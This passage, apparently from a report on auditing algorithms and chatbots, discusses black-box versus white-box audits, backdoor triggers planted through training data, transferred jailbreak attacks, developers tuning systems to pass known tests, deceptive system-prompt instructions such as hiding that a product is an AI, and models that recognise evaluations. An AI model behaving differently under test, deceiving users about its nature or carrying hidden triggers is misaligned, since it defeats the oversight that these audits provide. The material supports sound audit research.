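| Everyone | 1,300,000 | 650,000 |
| One in six | 217,000 | 108,000 |
| One in ten | 130,000 | 65,000 |
| One in a hundred | 13,000 | 6,500 |

If only a tenth of the people ask, the estimate falls from 1.3 million to 130,000. That is still a lot of people, but a regulator might respond to it differently.

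Multiplying by a tenth also assumes that people in every state are equally likely to ask. Encarnación and Metaxa cite research finding that after the 2022 ruling, searches for abortion-related terms rose 42% in states with immediate bans, compared with states that protect access. Suppose a restrictive state has North Dakota's 56% error rate, a protective state has Vermont's 1%, and each has 100,000 pregnancies. If a tenth of the people in each state ask, 5,700 get a wrong answer. If the same total number ask, but people in the restrictive state are 42% more likely to ask, about 6,650 get one. An auditor should therefore estimate exposure separately for each state.

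*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that interviewees frequently relied solely on a chatbot's answers when making health decisions. But these women already used chatbots for questions about sexual and reproductive health, so the finding does not show what share of all pregnant people would do the same.

The consequences depend on the mistake. *Skip the AI*, from If/When/How, a legal group that runs a free helpline, warns that bad information can delay care or increase legal risk. Someone who travels to another state after getting a wrong answer about its time limit may arrive too late for a legal abortion. Someone who wrongly believes that New Jersey has a waiting period might only arrange an extra day off work. Accuracy scores give both mistakes the same weight. They also do not distinguish between telling people that a legal abortion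 is illegal, which may stop them from seeking care, and telling them that an illegal one is legal.

Even a correct answer about the law may not protect someone. If/When/How's *Repro Legal Helpline Report 2026* (2026) describes a parent whose daughter had travelled to another state for an abortion and was afraid to tell her therapist. The helpline could confirm that the daughter had broken no law, but could not guarantee that the therapist would keep the abortion confidential, even if the law required it.

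Chatbots also help some people. Women on Web's *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* reports that people in places with restrictive laws are using them to find abortion information and care. As with the legal chatbots, the net effect depends on where these people would otherwise have looked.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The researchers in the abortion audit knew what a right answer was, but when a system makes predictions, the company can choose an outcome to predict that makes a harmful system look accurate.

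That happened with the health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their medical need. As Ragnedda and Ruiu explain, US health systems used it to pick patients for extra care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

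A white patient with three chronic illnesses and a Black patient with five might each cost $10,000 a year. If the algorithm predicts $10,000 for both, an auditor who compares predicted and actual costs will find no error and no racial gap, even though the sicker patient is no more likely to get help.

In a 2019 study in *Science*, researchers compared the scores with patients' health instead. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra care, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. That overstates the effect of changing the measure alone, because the 46.5% figure is for removing all of the disparity, and a retrained algorithm might remove only part of it.

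Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name the proxies a system uses and explain why those proxies represent the real goal. The housing association could make the same kind of mistake as the health systems. If it counted every conversation that did not lead to a phone call as a success, a tenant who gave up in frustration would improve the chatbot's score. An auditor could check for this by asking a sample of tenants whether their problem was solved.

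### Dials, limits and planned responses

Once auditors know which harms matter, someone has to keep watching for them. O'Neil compares this monitoring to a cockpit in which each serious concern has its own dial. In her OECD memo, she describes three steps.

1. State the concern in the form "It would be a problem if this group had a worse result on this outcome".
2. Turn the concern into one or more measurements, and consider what each of them misses.
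3. Decide who must report the measurements, how often and to whom, what reading is unacceptable, and what happens then.

O'Neil would install the dials for matters of life and death first, and she approves of how the EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. She cites Meta's settlement with the US Justice Department over housing advertisements as an example of the whole approach. The settlement specifies the harm (race and gender bias in who sees the ads), a statistical measure of it, a reporting schedule and performance thresholds.

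Her three possible measures of gender bias in hiring show why one may not be enough. In this invented example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the employer has set the limits and responses in advance.

| Dial | Women | Men | Result | Limit | Response if crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fit score | 66 | 68 | Gap of 2 points | Gap above 3 points | Examine what the software rewards |
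| Share in the top tier | 15% | 20% | Ratio of 0.75 | Ratio below 0.8 | Stop sorting by tier and review the cut-off |
| Share interviewed | 18% | 20% | Ratio of 0.90 | Ratio below 0.8 | Pause hiring and reconsider rejected women |

Only the share in the top tier crosses its limit, because many women fall just below the cut-off. Managers have compensated by interviewing some women from the middle tier. An employer that watched only the interviews would see no problem until a busier manager stopped looking beyond the top tier. The dial for tiers gives an earlier warning and shows that the cut-off needs fixing.

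A good limit reflects how severe the harm is, which the colours in the Ethical Matrix record. For Tessa, the limit for diet advice could have been a single harmful reply, with an instruction to switch the chatbot off the same day. An unhelpful reply about opening hours could wait for a monthly review. A regulator can also set a limit, such as the five-point limit in Colorado's draft rule. Whoever sets the limit should do so before seeing the results.

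The limit also has to apply to the right group. A chatbot with the abortion audit's results would meet a national target of 75% accuracy while answering most questions about North Dakota incorrectly. If each state had its own limit, the operator could have the chatbot refer North Dakotans to a human helpline until its answers improve.

### When organisations stop using an algorithm

The right response to some harmful systems may be to stop using them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted organisations to abandon, in areas such as hiring, policing, health care and welfare. At the time of the study, organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using 16.

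The campaigns tended to go through six phases, sometimes returning to earlier ones:

- **Discovery.** Someone notices a harm and starts to criticise the system.
- **Diagnosis.** Critics gather more evidence.
- **Dissemination.** They spread what they have found.
- **Dialogue.** They confront the algorithm's owner, who may respond, ignore them or try to discredit them.
- **Decision.** The owner, a court or a government decides what to do.
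- **Death.** The organisation stops using the algorithm.

An outside audit mainly helps to discover and diagnose problems, and what happens afterwards depends largely on other people. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care disabled people could receive through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. It cut many people's hours drastically, and nobody in the state could explain why. One person affected wrote to ask officials to turn it off and bring back human assessments. Arkansas abandoned it only after three years of work by the people affected, lawyers and the press, and a state court ruling.

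Other organisations acted within hours of learning about a harm. Johnson and colleagues link the outcome to several factors, including whether the public knew about the algorithm and could try it, how visible the criticism was, what regulators could do, and who the owner marketed the product to. Tessa, one of the 40 cases, was on a public website, where anyone could test it and post a screenshot. The people whose care RUGS reduced could not test it this way.

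The study is good evidence of how campaigns unfold, but it doesn't reliably measure how often audits work. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so the 60% that ended in abandonment is not a success rate for campaigns in general. They did not compare audited algorithms with similar unaudited ones. They also relied on public sources and acknowledge that organisations may have had unstated reasons for abandoning an algorithm, such as cost or shareholder pressure.

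The cases suggest that auditors should find out early who can stop a system. A finding about RUGS was more useful to lawyers who could take it to court than to officials who were defending the algorithm. Most of the abandoned systems were already in use when their owners gave them up, so they had often harmed people by then. A limit with a planned response can shorten the delay, because the organisation agrees what to do before it has a product to defend.

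### Who bears the harm

Combining all of this into one harm score would make systems easier to compare, but the total can improve while some people become much worse off. The auditor would calculate the score by multiplying the number of people affected by the severity of each loss and adding up the results.

Say the housing association has 10,000 tenants, 1,000 of whom speak little English, and is choosing between two versions of its chatbot. Each tenant asks one question, and all the questions are equally important.

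| | Wrong answers, fluent speakers | Wrong answers, others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 |
| Version B | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 850 |

Version B has the better total, but it quadruples the error rate for tenants who speak little English. These tenants may also find it harder to notice a mistake or complain about it, so more of their errors could turn into lasting losses.

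The association could count each of their wrong answers twice, which would make the scores 1,100 for version A and 1,250 for version B and reverse the ranking. But a weight of 1.2 would leave version B ahead. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell that the choice of weight decided the ranking.

A total can also leave out burdens that an organisation passes on to other people. Ragnedda and Ruiu point out that an automated system may save an institution money while applicants, patients or benefit claimants spend more time on paperwork and appeals. They want audits to count these burdens as part of the system's performance, and to check whether people can see and correct their data, reach a human with the authority to change the decision, and get a remedy in time. For example, an appeal that takes six months would be little use to a tenant who has to leave in four weeks.

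A single score is useful when an organisation has many systems and must decide which to investigate first. For a decision about one system, the auditor can publish a table with a row for each group, showing the number of people exposed, their error rate, the likely loss and the chance of remedy. If the association still preferred version B, it would have to explain its choice to the 400 tenants.

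## What an auditor cannot learn from outside

An outside auditor who asks the housing association's chatbot enough questions could estimate how often each version gives wrong answers to each group of tenants. The auditor would have more trouble finding out why version B fails people who speak little English, or ruling out a dangerous answer that no test has triggered. The auditor also has to trust that tenants get the same chatbot that was tested. Researchers disagree about how much these gaps matter and what kind of access would close them.

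### Two views of black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss too much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says this level of access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and has advantages of its own.

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can send a chatbot every message it might receive, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a clean result covers only those. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would push the output towards a failure, and so find inputs that nobody would think of typing. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. That last step needed only black-box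 access, which gives some support to the case for black-box audits, though Cen and Alur accept that such audits have blind spots.

Outputs also often don't show what caused them. If a chatbot declines to answer, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the reply. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, because its explanations often do not match how it reached the answer. Cen and Alur agree that outputs do not reveal what developers intended, and intent matters under much US law. But they object to relying only on alternatives such as development records, because the same training data can produce many models that behave differently. Someone who reads only those records cannot tell how the released model treats people.

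Those records can still help an auditor decide where to look. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. According to Cen and Alur, Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula earlier could have asked the company to justify it.

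The two papers disagree most directly about whether a company can cheat in an audit. Cen and Alur write that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice, whereas hiring managers under audit can misreport their preferences. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Their argument is stronger, since Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as unfinished work. The guarantee holds only if the auditor and the public get the same system and the company has not prepared it for the auditor's questions.

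Cen and Alur's case for black-box testing is stronger on cost and secrecy. Black-box tests reveal no trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse them after a company changes the kind of model it uses. Casper and colleagues respond to the secrecy point by proposing ways to inspect a model without taking a copy. Auditors could run their programs on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Both arrangements protect the weights, but they require the developer's cooperation and specialists whom a tenants' group probably could not afford.

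Much of the remaining disagreement disappears once the auditor says which question the audit should answer.

| Question | What queries can show | What more access would add |
|---|---|---|
| How does the system treat people in ordinary use? | Error rates and gaps between groups, if the questions resemble real ones | Real conversations and what happened afterwards |
| How badly could it fail? | Failures that someone manages to trigger | Stronger attacks that use the weights |
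| Why does it fail? | Clues from changing one part of the input at a time | Tests of separate components, and records of how people built it |

Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access and a realistic set of applicants to compare selection rates under New York City's hiring law. Access to the model's weights would not change the count of women the software rejected, but it could help an engineer find out why it rejected them.

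### Changing race and gender inside a model

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (January 2026), Cyberey, Ji and Evans tested whether access to the weights can reveal bias that paired tests miss. They changed a model's internal representation of race or gender instead of the words in the prompt.

As a language model reads a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a steering vector, their term for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. The audit then has four steps.

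1. Give the model texts that differ in gendered language or dialect, and use its internal numbers to calculate the vector *v*.
2. Give it the case to decide, such as a loan application with the gender removed, and subtract any trace of the concept that remains in its internal numbers.
3. Add a multiple of the vector, λ × *v*, with λ rising from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. One end makes the representation more masculine and the other more feminine, for example.
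4. Record the decision each time and fit a straight line. The slope is the model's sensitivity to the concept.

If a model convicted 30% of defendants at λ = −1, 40% at 0 and 50% at 1, its sensitivity would be 10 percentage points.

Cyberey and colleagues used paired tests and steering to look for bias in open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four simulated tasks. In one, a model decided whether to convict a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, in either African American English or standard English. The others were credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. For admissions and medicine, both methods found little bias in most models, which suggests that steering does not produce large effects on every task.

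The table shows three of the cases where the methods disagreed. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants, or more bad credit ratings for women. All figures are percentage points, and the steering figures are slopes.

| Model and decision | Paired test | Different paired test | Steering | Steering with another vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saul-7B, convictions | +2.9 (dialect) | −14.7 (stated race) | +19.7 | +4.6 |
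| Llama 3.1 8B, bad credit | −0.7 (stated gender) | −4.3 (names) | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Fin-Llama3, bad credit | +1.1 (stated gender) | −1.8 (names) | −3.7 | −2.2 |

Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents, looked only slightly biased when the auditors varied the dialect of the text, but highly sensitive when they steered its internal activations with a vector. The paired dialect test compares sentences that people might say, while the steering slope measures the effect of an artificial change that no defendant can make. The 17-point gap between the two results therefore doesn't show that the paired test missed discrimination against real defendants. The slope also depended on the dataset used to build the vector, and fell from 19.7 to 4.6 when the auditors used a different one.

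The credit results are more convincing. Stating an applicant's sex barely affected Llama 3.1's output, but steering suggested that the model rated men as worse risks. The researchers then ran another paired test with names that belong almost entirely to one sex, and found a gap close to the steering result. An outside auditor could therefore detect the bias by using the right cue. When the researchers included names that were up to 10% mixed, the gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3.

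Steering also seemed to have little effect on the rest of the decision. Credit history, savings and other legitimate details kept almost the same influence as before, whereas adding names changed their influence more. But the method assumes that a concept like race lies along a straight line inside the model, and it does not identify which words in an application trigger the bias. It also requires the weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed commercial model. An auditor with both internal and external access could use steering to find a suspicious sensitivity, then check whether it appears with inputs that real people would send.

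### Hidden faults in stroke predictions

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor can find serious faults through queries alone. They planted the faults themselves, so they knew what the auditor should find.

They used records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to train eight models that predicted death, or death or dependency, within six months. From each they made three faulty copies, which gave them 24 faulty models and 8 clean ones. Each copy had one of these faults:

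- It underestimated the risk for a group of patients, such as older people with a particular symptom. The error was large enough to turn a true prediction of 50% into 27%.
- It reversed a known risk factor, so that a symptom of severe stroke lowered the predicted risk.
- It made the risk jump at an arbitrary point, for example at a certain blood pressure.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, which could write code to request predictions for any invented patient but could not see inside the models. It audited each model three times without knowing which were faulty. Liu and Yang set the scoring rules beforehand, had a program apply them, and later checked that GPT-6 Astra had not tried to look inside the tool.

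GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the researchers counted the 72 audits as 24 independent results and put the true rate between 80% and 99%. GPT-6 Astra missed only the weakest of the reversed risk factors. A conventional program the researchers wrote to look for these three kinds of fault found all 24.

However, the audits also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Most of these were real features of the model but were too small to pass. The researchers could not find 164 others, which may hold only for the patients that GPT-6 Astra had invented, or not at all. The planted fault was almost always listed first, which would help an auditor who already knew that the model was faulty. But 21 of 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem, and the first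 one passed the check in only six. A hospital should therefore test each reported problem before acting on it.

Queries also could not show which unexpected relationships were true of patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 of them in the clean models, and 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. An auditor needs records of real outcomes to distinguish discoveries from mistakes.

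Access to the weights made little difference to how well GPT-6 Astra described two neural networks, but neither had faults, so the study does not show whether the weights would help to find them. The study's models were also much easier to explore than a chatbot, because each took 25 inputs and returned a precise number, and GPT-6 Astra could test many invented patients at once. The subgroup faults affected 6–13% of patients, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The study is good evidence that outsiders can find large, common faults in a narrow prediction tool, but it does not show whether they would find a rare failure of an unknown kind in a chatbot.

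### How many clean trials are enough?

Rare failures are a problem even when the auditor knows exactly what to look for. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

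*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 100 |

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an auditor cannot exclude a failure rate of about 0.1%. If Tessa had served the nearly 70,000 people who used the eating disorder helpline in 2022, that rate would have meant harmful advice for about 70 of them. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/3,000, or 0.16%.

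The formula assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. An auditor who asks 100 questions 30 times each has 3,000 replies, but if the chatbot responds to a question the same way every time, there are only 100 independent trials. The upper bound is then about 3%, not 0.1%. Repeating a question helps measure the noise floor but gives little information about questions the auditor left out.

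Random sampling also will not find a failure that depends on a particular trigger. Someone who tampers with training data can teach a model to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase, and ordinary conversations may never contain that phrase. Access to the weights gives an auditor better ways to search, but not certainty. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet thoroughly explained what large models do. For the most serious harms, the association could instead limit the damage, for example by having the chatbot pass every question about an imminent eviction to a person.

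### Choosing queries that matter

Auditors can measure common problems with fewer queries if they choose the inputs carefully. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), a method for estimating how much better a system works for one group than another.

BAFA measures the difference in AUC between groups. For a hate speech filter, AUC is the probability that the filter gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about men and 0.80 for comments about women, the difference is 0.10. The auditor needs a large collection of comments, each correctly labeled as toxic or harmless and marked with the group it mentions, but does not have to send them all to the filter.

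1. Send the filter a small sample with comments from each group, and record its scores.
2. Train two small language models to imitate those scores. Both have to stay close to the filter's answers so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible.
3. Treat the two gaps as the upper and lower limits of the estimate. If they are close enough, stop and report the midpoint.
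4. Otherwise, find the comments on which the two imitators disagree most, send those to the filter, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose one imitator gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. The filter's real score will rule out at least one of them. If both predict 0.8, the auditor will probably learn little from the real score.

Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which picks comments at random from each group. They counted how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

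| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech filter | 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Hate speech filter | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing jobs from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing jobs from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is a favourable case, because the researchers had deliberately made that filter very biased and it resembled the models they used as imitators. With GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, and its limits were less reliable. GPT-4.1-mini's real gap was only 0.02 to 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be as large as the gap.

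BAFA also requires an auditor to train two models repeatedly in exchange for making fewer queries, so it makes most sense when queries are expensive or a company restricts them. It is not designed to find the worst failure because it focuses on an average gap. Its result describes the system only at the time of the test.

### When someone swaps the model

A company may change its model without telling anyone. A reseller, which charges customers for access to other companies' models, may never have supplied the advertised model, because it can save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper one.

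*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses obscure facts to detect whether a reseller's version of a model differs from the official one. A model may always give the same wrong date for a minor historical event, while other models give different dates. The researchers ask the official version for such facts and keep the questions it answers consistently, whether or not the answers are right. They then ask the reseller's version the same questions and check whether it disagrees with the recorded answers more often than the official version disagrees with itself.

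In a test on 16 models, the method detected all 155 swaps for a model in the same or a lower price tier, with no false alarms in 16 comparisons without a swap. Fang and colleagues then tested 28 models on six resellers' platforms and flagged seven, six of them versions of Claude. A flag shows that the answers differ, but not why. On one platform, the answers from the supposed Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the recorded ones 47.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the official version. Two of the seven flags were close to the threshold. If all 28 models were genuine, testing at the 5% significance level would produce at most one or two false flags on average.

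A reseller can make detection harder by swapping the model for only some requests. The method needed two rounds of questions to catch 95% of such cases, and it did so only when the reseller diverted at least 15–34% of requests to a budget model or 22–55% to a substitute in the same class. A reseller that diverted 5% would probably go undetected.

The housing association could detect updates in a similar way, by saving its chatbot's answers to a fixed set of tenancy questions on the day of the audit and repeating the questions every week. Questions about obscure facts might not work, because a housing chatbot may refuse to answer them. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to repeat the audit, though it would not prove that the chatbot had become worse.

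### Instructions that users cannot see

A deployer can change a model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, without changing the model itself. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. A language model suggested passages that protected users or worked against them, and trained reviewers checked its suggestions. The study classed an instruction as problematic only if three experts all agreed.

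Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one instruction that protected users, and 34 had at least one that worked against their interests. One prompt included the instruction "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." An auditor could discover this by asking the chatbot what it is. Another instructed the assistant to work personal information into its replies without explaining where it came from. That would be much harder to detect, because a reply that draws on personal information can look like one that suits the user by chance.

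Lin and colleagues read the prompts but did not test how the products behaved. A model may ignore an instruction, so the 34 products did not necessarily harm anyone. Some of the classifications are also debatable, such as when a coding assistant acts without asking for confirmation. The researchers compared copies of the prompts from different sources and contacted the collections' maintainers, but some prompts may still be old or incomplete. The collections are also not a random sample of products.

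They propose that developers submit their prompts to independent reviewers, who would keep them confidential and publish only whether each product passed. This would be fairly easy for the housing association, because it wrote the instructions itself. An auditor could learn from them in a few minutes that the chatbot must keep its replies short, and then check whether those replies leave out the right to appeal.

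### Special treatment for auditors

A company that recognises an auditor can give that person better answers than it gives other users. It might identify the auditor from the account, the time of day or a burst of similar questions. To avoid this, Fang and colleagues make their questions look ordinary and generate new ones, but they accept that their method fails if a reseller recognises every audit question and sends it to the genuine model.

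The housing association's auditor could ask tenants to put some of the test questions to the chatbot from their own phones, and compare the replies. If tenants get wrong answers to 12% of the questions and the auditor gets 5%, the difference could be deliberate, or it could arise because the chatbot uses what it remembers about each tenant. The auditor would need the association's records to tell which.

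Even without the company's involvement, a model may suspect that it is being tested. Alignment evaluations check whether a model misbehaves when it acts on its own. During such evaluations, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be undergoing one, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute. These evaluations often involve unusual situations, so the figure does not show how often a model would suspect that an ordinary question about rent was a test. In the hiring, lending and emergency-care tests described earlier, models rarely recognised well-disguised fairness tests. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, so an auditor can check by comparing its replies to test questions with its replies to similar questions from real users.

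### Logs, version records and legal powers

Many of these gaps are easier to close than an auditor without the weights might expect. A dated version record would list every change to the model, instructions, search tool and documents. The auditor could then tell which findings still apply and repeat only the tests that a change might affect. The association could keep such a record for its own parts of the chatbot but would depend on the developer to report changes to the model.

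Logs of real conversations would show what tenants ask and how often, which outside tests cannot establish. They would also give the auditor a large sample to search for rare failures, though someone would still have to identify the wrong answers. If the logs included the passages that the search tool found, the auditor could see whether an old notice period came from last year's policy or from a misreading of the current one. The logs contain personal information, so the association would have to remove names or let the auditor read them on its premises.

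The developer's test results would help the auditor avoid repeating work and look for what the developer missed. Casper and colleagues add that details of training can suggest biases to test for, as when the people who rated the model's answers all came from similar backgrounds.

Companies rarely have to provide any of this. When Cen and Alur reviewed the law in 2024, the EU's Digital Services Act gave researchers special access to platforms' data and systems, but the risk-assessment rules in California's privacy law did not require businesses to reveal trade secrets. An auditor with legal powers could demand the logs, forbid the company from deleting them, and choose which period to examine.

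The law can also determine who is disadvantaged when evidence is missing. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, which starts from a presumption and checks whether the data are strong enough to reject it. A company benefits from handing over as little data as possible if its system is presumed to comply, but has a reason to provide more if the system is presumed not to. They point out that New York City's hiring law calls for a "statistically significant" audit without specifying which presumption the data must reject.

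Suppose a regulator allows a chatbot to give dangerous advice in at most 0.5% of conversations, and a company supplies 300 random conversations with no failures. If the regulator presumes compliance, the chatbot passes, because nothing in the data counts against it. If the regulator presumes non-compliance, the chatbot does not pass yet, because its failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The company would have to supply about 600 random conversations with no failures to show that the rate is below the limit.
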